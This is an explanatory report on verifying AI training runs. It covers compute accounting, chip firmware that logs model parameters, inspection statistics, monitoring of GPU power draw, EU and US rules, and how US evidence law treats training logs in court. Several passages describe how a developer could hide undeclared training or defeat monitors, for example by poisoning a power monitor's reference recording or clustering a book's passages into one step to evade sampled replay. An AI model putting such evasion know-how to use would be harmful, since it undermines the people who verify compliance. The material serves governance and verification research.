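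*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a processor and enclosure to existing machines would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five, including the time for them to spread through the world's data centers. The forum post *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* puts the earliest date for protections built into NVIDIA's chips at 2028, and only if the company could change its plans immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that, with a serious effort, verifying rules on AI development using special-purpose hardware in data centers could be possible within a few years.

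## Coverage: showing that no training was left out of the record

An attestation, log, replay or proof covers only one run. Suppose a trainer has a flawless record of the toy run that ends at w = 1.0768. The next day, the trainer uses the same machine to train a second model from w = 0 on the single example (1, 5) and gets w = 0.5. Every line of the first record is still correct, and no check of that record could reveal the second run.

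To rule out a second run, the verifier needs evidence about the machine, because training takes chips and time. If the toy machine does one step a minute, the four recorded steps took four minutes. If it was on for ten minutes, it could have run six more steps, but if it was on for only four, it had no time for anything else. For a large developer, the verifier needs a list of every chip the developer could have used and an account of what each one was doing, which researchers call compute accounting.

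### Adding up the chip time

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce its output. Computing the gradients takes about four more. The example below uses a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 16,384 H100 GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

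| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared training | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Speed of all the chips | 16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second |
| Time the training needs | 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6.6 × 10¹⁸ | 67 days |
| Time the chips were running | given | 90 days |
| Room for other training | 23 days at the same speed | 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations |

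Even if the record of the declared run is perfect, the trainer could have used the other 23 days to train a second model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold.

A verifier can check most of these inputs. It can count the parameters in the finished model, read the number of tokens from the transcript, and replay sampled steps to test whether the trainer processed those tokens. Inspectors can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Delivery dates and electricity bills help show how long the chips were running.

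The speed is harder to check. Shavit puts the H100's top speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data. If these chips averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ instead of 4 × 10¹⁴, the declared run would take only 54 days. They could then do another 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the remaining 36 days, twice as many as at the lower speed. A verifier who knew only the top speed would have to allow for about 9 × 10²⁵ extra operations. Timing some repeated steps on the same chips would narrow the range, as long as the trainer did not slow the chips down for the test.

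Another difficulty is deciding which operations count as "useful". To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a trainer that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations may be recomputation of this kind, but a verifier who accepts such gaps without checking could miss undeclared work.

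The rule of thumb also needs adjusting for today's models. For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier has to count only the parameters used for each token. For reinforcement learning, the verifier also has to count the tokens in the answers the model writes, at about two operations per parameter for each token.

Some chips are always broken, held in reserve or waiting for installation, so unexplained chip time is not evidence of a hidden run. Dean and Larsen ask companies to estimate this idle time, which is 7% of the total in their example. The company would publish a breakdown of its computing time, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of this scheme, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

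How much training a company could hide in 6% depends on how many chips it has. For the 16,384 chips over 90 days, 6% is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. With 54,000 such chips it reaches the threshold, and with a million it is nearly 2 × 10²⁶, about five times the declared run in the example.

### Chips that log what is in their memory

Shavit's proposal gets its evidence from the chips themselves. It has three parts:

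1. **Logging.** At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly stops the chip and hashes the model parameters in its memory. The trainer stores the parameters. The hash stays in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. **Inspection.** Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. The trainer has to produce a transcript that explains each hash.
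3. **Ownership.** Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, so that the inspectors can draw from all of them.

In the toy case, the chip might log the hash of 0.92, which the trainer can explain by pointing to step 2 of its record. If the chip logs the hash of 0.5, nothing in the record matches it. The trainer then has to disclose the second run or fail the inspection. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

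In a large run, each chip holds only part of the model, but that part contains millions or billions of numbers that another run would be very unlikely to produce. The trainer could still invent a transcript that leads to those numbers. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on a reliable Proof-of-Training-Transcript, and building one is still an open problem.

The inspectors have to examine the chips in person. Shavit accepts that a trainer with unlimited physical access could defeat the chip's attestation and firmware protections, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. Trainers who do not want inspectors in their data centers could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

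### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a hidden run uses a share q of the trainer's chips for T days, and each chip logs its memory f times a day on average. A chip in the run has a chance of e⁻ᶠᵀ of logging nothing in that time. If inspectors check s chips, their chance of finding at least one hash from the run is

1 − (1 − q(1 − e⁻ᶠᵀ))ˢ

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, so f is 0.1. A second run that used all 16,384 chips for the spare 23 days would leave a hash on about 90% of them. Inspecting one chip would then have a 90% chance of revealing the second run, and inspecting two would have a 99% chance.

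Smaller hidden runs take far more inspections to detect. If the hidden run used 1% of the chips for 30 days, inspectors would have to check 242 chips for a 90% chance of finding it. At the speed in the example, that run would involve only 1.7 × 10²³ operations.

Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit does not show that the run later exceeded it.

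| Limit on training (operations) | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

If several companies or a whole country might pool their chips for one run, inspectors have to treat all those chips as a single stock. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. By Shavit's formula, enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ operations across that stock would take roughly 154,000 inspections a year. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, which would mean about 155 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

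That calculation assumes that every chip is in the directory and has the right firmware. Shavit notes that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to find them. New chips are easier to track, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. The directory would track each chip from the factory to its final owner and record any later resale.

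However, a chip's owner is not always its user. Some developers mainly rent their computing power from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a verifier checking one developer would also need its cloud providers' rental records. The title of Epoch AI's May article indicates that the leading developers do not yet use the majority of the world's AI chips, so checking only those developers would miss most chips.

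Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modeling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognize which jobs are AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging. The scheme would then rule out forbidden runs only on the monitored chips, and a trainer could still carry one out on the exempt chips.

### Which measures could be ready soon

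Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which first appeared in November 2024, as a catalogue of ways for states to check each other's AI development. They rated how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register of chip owners and locations | high | under 1 year |
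| Register of training transcripts | high | under 1 year |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | high | under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data center | high | under 2 years |
| Comparing power draw and similar signals with a recorded baseline | high | under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | medium | under 1 year |
| Repeating parts of the declared work | medium | 1–5 years |
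| Secure processors added to AI chips | medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means a measure needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. For all the ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly.

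Compute accounting has a shorter timeline than repeating declared work, one of the main methods it relies on. Without that method, the verifier would have to trust the trainer's account of the 67 days in the example or find another way to show that the chips were not training a large model.

One such way is to limit communication between chips. Operators could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a trained language model, because text questions and answers contain little data. But training one large model across many groups would be too slow, because the groups would have to exchange gradients constantly. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code or measuring how busy the chips were.

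The limits would also obstruct legitimate work that moves more data, such as generating video. They would lose their value if researchers found ways to train large models over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart expect such progress to make it harder to exempt small data centers from monitoring.

One recommendation for finding undeclared sites is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. Satellites can spot a large data center being built but are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Whistleblowers and staff interviews could provide evidence that no instrument can, because an employee may know about a run that left no trace in any record.

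### Watching the electricity supply

Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the chips might reveal undeclared work without any access to the trainer's code. The total energy turns out to be a poor guide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss, using measurements on NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. The energy per operation varies so much that, in the worst case, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in the declared number format, and chips calculate faster in some other formats.)

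The limit fell to 0.059 in the most favorable case, where the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions. At that share, with 16,384 H100s running for 90 days, the meter could still miss about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than the European threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier has to establish by other means.

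The pattern of the current over time contains more information than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier records the pattern of current that the declared work produces and raises an alarm when the current departs from it, rather than trying to count operations. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training, answering requests or doing other work.

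The monitor used a statistical model fitted only to recordings of the declared work, which was idling and answering requests. It examined new recordings in five-second windows starting one second apart, and raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. On the test day, the GPU ran 188 short episodes of training hidden among declared requests, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began.

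There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It answered requests for less than half an hour without a false alarm, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour.

This method looks most useful in cases like the 23 spare days in the example, because the trainer would have to declare the chips idle. But one false alarm per 8.35 idle hours on each of 16,384 GPUs would mean about 2,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could perhaps respond only when many GPUs raised an alarm together, since a large run needs many at once. Kimpson tested one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work in a large data center.

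An alarm also shows only that the GPU did undeclared work, which may not be AI training. The monitor signaled an alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran computations unrelated to AI. Inspectors would have to find out what had happened in each case.

The method depends on an honest reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the trainer's own chips. If the recording leaves out a type of declared work, the mistake is usually obvious because the monitor gives constant alarms. When idling was left out, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But if the trainer secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

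Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and spread it over several days. A reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier should also occasionally run known training to test whether the monitor detects it, although a monitor that catches ordinary training may still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

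### What present rules require

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations must itself notify the European Commission. The Commission can request documents and evaluate models, but the Act does not require developers to account for their chips. A provider that trained a second model in the 23 spare days would have to report it, but an accurate report on the first model would not reveal the second.

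The EU AI Act's logging duty does not fill this gap. *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system". It does not mention training runs, training data or checkpoints, although "lifetime" might seem to include training. Its listed purposes for the logs are identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release and monitoring its operation. For certain biometric systems, the logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who checked the results.

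Article 12 also applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, not to every large model. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only temporarily, as Kimpson and colleagues note. California's SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced models, uses the same threshold. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called that threshold a starting point that may miss some capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

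A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not help outsiders tell whether a developer had crossed it. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and public estimates are a weak substitute. Kaplan writes that estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Earlier, in March 2025, Willison (2025) published a correction from Anthropic that its Sonnet 3.7 model did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model.

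Overestimating the declared run's compute makes the trainer look more honest than it may be, because it understates the capacity left for undeclared training. If a verifier believed that the run had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, the chips would appear to have had capacity for about 10²⁴ more operations, when the true figure would be 13 times as large.

More efficient training also makes coverage harder. As the computation needed for a capable model falls, inspectors have to look for smaller runs, which takes more inspections. backslashN worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

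Some current proposals would give outsiders more to check than one number per model. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk teams have. Dean and Larsen's plan would require a company to describe perhaps 30 randomly selected projects that it had classified as not advancing its models' capabilities, and to list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

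Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, and later move them into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry liability. They also want each company to state that it is not using outside computing power to get around the accounts. An auditor may be unable to confirm this, but executives would have to consider the legal consequences if someone later showed it was false.

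## Authenticity and reliability of digital records in United States courts

In court, a training log must satisfy the rules of evidence before a jury may consider it. United States federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party objecting to it is its opponent. The judge decides whether the item is admissible, meaning that the jury may consider it. The jury then decides how much it proves, which is its evidential weight. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides both.

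### Five questions and their standards of proof

| Question | What it asks | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance (Rule 401) | Does the item make a fact that matters in the case more or less likely? | low |
| Authenticity (Rule 901) | Is the item what its proponent claims it is? | a reasonable jury could find that it is |
| Hearsay (Rules 801 to 807) | Is it a person's statement from outside the courtroom, and if so, does an exception apply? | the judge finds it more likely than not that an exception applies |
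| Reliability (Rule 702) | If the evidence takes expertise, does it come from sound methods, soundly applied? | the judge finds it more likely than not that it does |
| Weight | How much does the item prove? | no minimum |

Lawyers call the "more likely than not" standard a preponderance of the evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, traces both standards to the Supreme Court. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Court required a preponderance for preliminary facts that the judge decides. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), it held that under the lower standard, the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact.

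A training log passes the test for authenticity if a reasonable jury could believe the engineer who produced it, even if the judge thinks there is only a 40% chance that the log is genuine. However, an expert could not give an opinion based on a method that the judge thought had only a 40% chance of being sound.

Courts have often confused the preponderance standard with the reasonable-jury standard. According to Furman, many judges treated the requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight for the jury, until a 2023 amendment wrote the preponderance standard into Rule 702. In May 2026, the committee recommended publishing a similar amendment to Rule 104(a), the general rule on preliminary questions. It also wants the reasonable-jury standard to cover all questions of relevance, while the current text applies it only when relevance depends on another fact, such as whether a log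 belongs to the model in dispute.

When deciding preliminary questions, the judge may consider material that the jury might never see. An auditor's written report on repeated training steps could therefore help a developer get its log admitted, even if the report were inadmissible hearsay.

### When a gap in the chain of custody matters

The chain of custody, the documented history of who held an item and what they did with it, is one way to establish authenticity. It matters most for things that look alike, such as bags of white powder. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that gaps in the chain normally affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility. But a judge should exclude an item if the gap is so serious that no reasonable jury could find that the item is the original, in substantially its original condition.

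Like the powder, a computer file can be altered without leaving a visible mark, for example by changing 0.92 to 0.93. Suppose a developer finishes the toy run on 1 March, its lawyers copy the log on 1 June, and nobody knows who had access to the disk in between.

| Other evidence about the log | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| A timestamping authority signed the log's digest on 1 March, and the June copy matches it | The judge admits the log, and the gap hardly matters |
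| There is no early digest, but an engineer recognizes the log and describes the access controls | The judge admits the log, and the opponent can argue that someone changed it |
| There is no early digest, and no witness knows where the file came from | The judge probably excludes the log |

A digest helps only with gaps in custody after someone computes it. For the earlier period, including the run itself, the developer needs evidence about who could write to the log.

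Several verification schemes delete most checkpoints to save storage, but a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic information once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party permanently loses such information because it failed to take these steps, and it intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavorable to that party. A developer that routinely deletes a run's checkpoints should therefore stop when it learns of a claim about that run.

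### Authenticating a digital record

Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to produce enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the proponent says it is. Rule 901(b) gives examples of such evidence, including testimony from a witness with knowledge and, in Rule 901(b)(9), evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". For the toy log, evidence under Rule 901(b)(9) could be a description of how the logging program records each batch and each new value of w, and tests showing that it records them correctly.

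Since 2017, a proponent has been able to authenticate digital records with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, and the certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person must sign the certificate, and the proponent must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

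According to the committee note on Rule 902(14), a copy is not identical to the original if their hash values differ, and it is highly improbable that the two files differ if the values match. The note also allows other reliable methods that future technology may provide.

Suppose a developer's disk contains the fabricated log of the toy run, in which step 1 leads from 0 to 0.3. A forensic examiner copies the file, confirms that the copy's hash matches the original's, and signs a truthful certificate. The court then has an exact copy of a false log, since the examiner had no reason to check whether step 1 really led to 0.3.

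The note on Rule 902(13) describes a similar limit, using the example of a printed webpage in a defamation case. A certificate can establish that the printout shows the page, but the defendant can still deny having posted the statement on it. Likewise, a certificate for a spreadsheet establishes that it came from the computer, but the opponent can still object that its information is unreliable.

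### Machine output, human statements and business records

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the courtroom, offered to prove that what the person asserted is true. Courts generally exclude it because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person about it.

Output that a machine produces on its own is usually not hearsay, since the rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally reentering the United States said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. Prosecutors used a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labeled it automatically, but that it would have been hearsay if a person had done so by hand.

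A training log contains both program output and statements by people. The value 0.92 after step 2 comes from a program. If an employee typed "licensed text" as the source of a dataset, that entry is the employee's statement, and a developer that wants to rely on it needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

The obvious one is Rule 803(6), for business records. The proponent has to show that:

- someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time
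- the business kept the record in the course of its regular activity
- making such records was a regular practice

A records custodian can testify that a record meets the conditions of the business-records exception to the hearsay rule, or a qualified person can certify this under Rule 902(11). The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way the business prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

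A record that a company makes for a lawsuit may not qualify as a business record. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train engineer's statement about an accident, which the railroad had offered as a business record. The Court reasoned that such statements were mainly useful for litigation, not for running a railroad. A developer's training logs are more likely to qualify if it logs every run and its engineers use the logs to find errors than if it writes a special log after receiving a lawyer's letter.

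The hearsay rule affects the two sides differently. A party's own statement is not hearsay when the other side offers it against that party. An author could therefore rely on an entry in the opposing party's log that lists her book without having to show that the log is a business record.

### How courts have used Rule 901(b)(9)

Rule 901(b)(9) seems well suited to training logs, but parties rarely rely on it in reported cases. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, reports that a search of two large legal databases found only 19 federal opinions on authentication under this rule from 1 January 2020 to 1 April 2026.

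The evidence was admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19 cases. In the other seven, the court excluded it or found that the trial judge should have excluded it. The proponent used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases, both among the 12. More often, the court itself mentioned the rule, or the opponent argued that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method of authentication.

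According to the essay, the sample is incomplete because many rulings on evidence never lead to a written opinion in these databases. A printout from an electric scale, for example, may go uncontested. Nearly all the disputed evidence came from more complex technology such as phones, computers and location trackers. Only one case involved evidence allegedly produced with AI.

That case was *United States v. Gogic*, in the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors sought to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages between the defendant and other people. Someone had allegedly used AI to decrypt and organize the messages. In October 2025, the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets as a category, finding that the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter,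 later noted that the court had arguably mistaken a question of reliability for one of authenticity.

The wording of Rule 901(b)(9) makes it easy to confuse authenticity with reliability, because a proponent has to show that a system gives accurate results, which is a question of reliability. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi court found that data on a UPS truck's movements were not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. By contrast, in *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court accepted testimony from a woman who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail, although she did not know how the device worked internally.

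A developer cannot predict which approach a judge will take. Its certificate should therefore explain how the logging program works and how engineers tested it, even if some judges would accept less detail.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, has argued for repealing Rule 901(b)(9) because it deals with systems that generate evidence, while the other examples in Rule 901(b) deal with particular items. The essay also treats the rule as misplaced but suggests keeping it for now. The Federal Rules contain no reliability test that applies to all evidence, so without this rule a court might admit some computer records even if no one had shown that the system was accurate.

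### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has been considering since October 2023 whether evidence from AI systems needs a rule of its own. If an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 lets the judge examine the method. But a party could also offer the output through a witness who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button", and it is unclear whether Rule 702 then applies. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It released a first version for public comment on 15 August 2025 and preferred a longer one in May 2026:

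| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence covered | "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if it came from a witness | the same, but only for products of artificial intelligence |
| Test | the reliability requirements of Rule 702 | the same requirements, written out in the rule |
| Is an expert necessary? | not stated | ordinarily yes, with exceptions in exceptional circumstances |
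| Notice to the other side | not mentioned | required |
| Exemption | simple scientific instruments | facts that a judge may accept without proof |

Public comments on the first version were mixed, according to Furman. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad because it could cover almost any software. The Department of Justice argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative, as the law firm Proskauer reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association also called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

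The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm, feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, responded to a related worry, that the rule would help parties do without an expert, by writing that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's point is persuasive because a rule that adds a test for such evidence should make it harder to admit.

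Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. But a witness at a hearing on the rule had found no reported case of anyone trying to offer conclusions from generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). These accounts are compatible because the witness searched only for generative AI, while the others may have had facial recognition and similar tools in mind.

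At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until technology experts and lawyers had examined it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect.

The committee also has a working draft of Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. An opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. The proponent would then have to convince the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee was not rushing to adopt this rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge.

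Both drafts were on the agenda of a symposium planned for the committee's autumn meeting on 15 October 2026. On 16 October, IBTimes UK reported that the rule changes were still under consideration and that OpenAI and Meta had warned about deepfakes in court. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. It is unclear whether the committee voted on either draft in October. Neither is in force, so a judge who receives a training log today has to apply the existing rules.

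### A training log in court

Suppose a novelist sues a developer for training a language model on her book without permission. The developer offers a hash-chained log of the run. A timestamping authority signed the final digest on the day the run ended. The log contains a hash of every short stretch of text in the training data, as in Liu and Sharma's system, and a search for the book finds no match.

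The novelist has to prove copying by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that copying was more likely than not. The developer only needs enough evidence to keep the jury from finding that, so it doesn't have to prove that the book was absent.

| Question | What the developer has to show | Witness or certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The log belongs to the model in dispute | An engineer who can match the model file to the last entry |
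| Authenticity of the log | The logging program wrote it during the run | The engineer, or a Rule 902(13) certificate |
| Authenticity of the court's copy | The copy is identical to the original | A forensic examiner's Rule 902(14) certificate |
| Hearsay | Any entries that employees wrote are business records | A records custodian, or a Rule 902(11) certificate |
| Reliability | The failed search is good evidence that the run did not use the book | An expert witness |

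**Relevance** is easy to establish if the log ends with a hash of the released model. If the developer trained the model further after the log ended, or started from an existing model, the log still has some relevance, but the novelist can point to the stages it does not cover.

**Authenticity.** The novelist probably cannot keep the log out of evidence by saying that anyone could forge one. The Iowa Supreme Court held that merely suggesting that a video might be a deepfake is not enough to exclude it, as the legal blog internetcases reported in October 2026. Furman also cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), where an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration that text messages are easy to fake, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. A demonstration that forges the toy log could be excluded for the same reason.

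The novelist would have a much stronger objection if an expert repeated a recorded step and got a different result. Under the current rules, the judge would probably still admit the log and let the jury decide whom to believe. Draft Rule 901(c) might not change this, because it applies only to fabrication by generative AI, and a trainer could invent checkpoints with a few lines of ordinary code.

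The parameter values and text hashes come from a program, so they are probably not hearsay. An employee's note that a dataset contained no novels would have to fall under the business-records exception. Rule 803(7), a related exception, lets a party use the absence of an entry as evidence that something did not happen, if the business regularly recorded such things. The developer could use it if employees kept a register of all the books they acquired for training and the novelist's book was not in it. The novelist could reply that the register left out books from pirate websites, which would make the absence of her book much weaker evidence that the developer never acquired it.

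**Reliability.** The expert would have to concede that the search can miss translations and heavily edited copies. The developer also has to show that the logged text is the text the machine used, and replaying a sample of steps may provide little evidence of this for a single book. Suppose the novel has 130,000 tokens and the training program divides it into 16 passages of up to 8,192 tokens. If shuffling puts each passage in a different step and a verifier replays 1% of the steps, the chance of checking at least one of the 16 is

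1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

To have a 95% chance of detecting the fraud, the verifier would have to replay about 17% of the run. A dishonest developer could cut the chance of detection from 15% to 1% by putting all 16 passages in one step. An expert who told the jury that sampling catches 95% of cheating would be giving the figure for a much larger fraud, such as one with 300 false steps.

Even if the judge admits everything, the jury decides how much weight to give the log and may believe other evidence instead. If the model can recite several pages of the novel, and those pages are not freely available elsewhere, the jury might reasonably conclude that the log is false or incomplete. The log would be more persuasive if an independent party had kept its digests and the developer could account for the rest of its chip time.

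### Computer record or expert matter?

A certificate should be enough to establish that the log contains certain entries and that the court has an exact copy, but most of what the developer wants to prove with the log requires an expert. If the parties disagree only about the date a run ended, the timestamp and the certificates may settle the matter without one.

The claim that the developer never trained on the book is different, because it depends on how the search works and what the log might have missed. Similarly, the court in *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), a case in the *Texas Law Review* essay's sample, suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the underlying data.

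The developer might try to avoid calling an expert by having an employee run the search and print "0 matches". It could argue that *Gafford* allowed a witness to describe an AirTag's location without knowing how the device worked. But most jurors understand what a location tracker does, while few would know how a search of hashes could miss a book. The witness in *Gafford* had also used the AirTag herself to look for missing mail. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialized knowledge, so a judge should not let the employee explain what the result means for the novelist's claim.

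The redraft of Rule 707 would probably not settle this issue. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that searches for identical hashes does not clearly do any of these. The 2025 wording, "machine-generated evidence", would have covered the search more clearly. Under the redraft, the result of a memorization test on passages from the book is more likely than the search result to count as a product of AI.

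Even the certificate may need an expert to sign it. The essay quotes a treatise by the law professor Victor Gold, who writes that if judging a system's accuracy takes specialized knowledge, the certificate should establish that the signer is an expert. An engineer who built the logging program could qualify, but that engineer works for the developer and so is not independent.

An expert in court also gives the novelist someone to cross-examine. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a business-backed group, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether a party can meaningfully test admitted AI evidence at trial when no expert is there to answer questions. The same problem arises with a hash search. The novelist would want to ask how many words had to match, whether the logging program could have skipped a batch, and how the witness knows there was no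 second run.

Her own expert would need to examine the log, the software and perhaps the training data. The developer may object that these are trade secrets. A judge can issue a protective order that lets her lawyers and expert see the material without making it public. Her expert could then replay the steps that matter most, instead of relying on the developer's choice of tests.

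## Legal presumptions that a computer or ledger record is correct

In a United States court, a party that relies on a training log has to produce some evidence that the logging program works. An English criminal court would presume that the program works unless someone gave the court a reason to doubt it. This is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that makes a court treat something as true until there is evidence against it.

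A presumption matters most when there is no evidence. Suppose a case depends on whether the program that logged the toy run was working, and neither side has evidence either way. The party relying on the log has the burden of proof, so it would normally lose on this point. A presumption that the program was working lets that party win the point unless its opponent can find a fault in a program it may never have seen.

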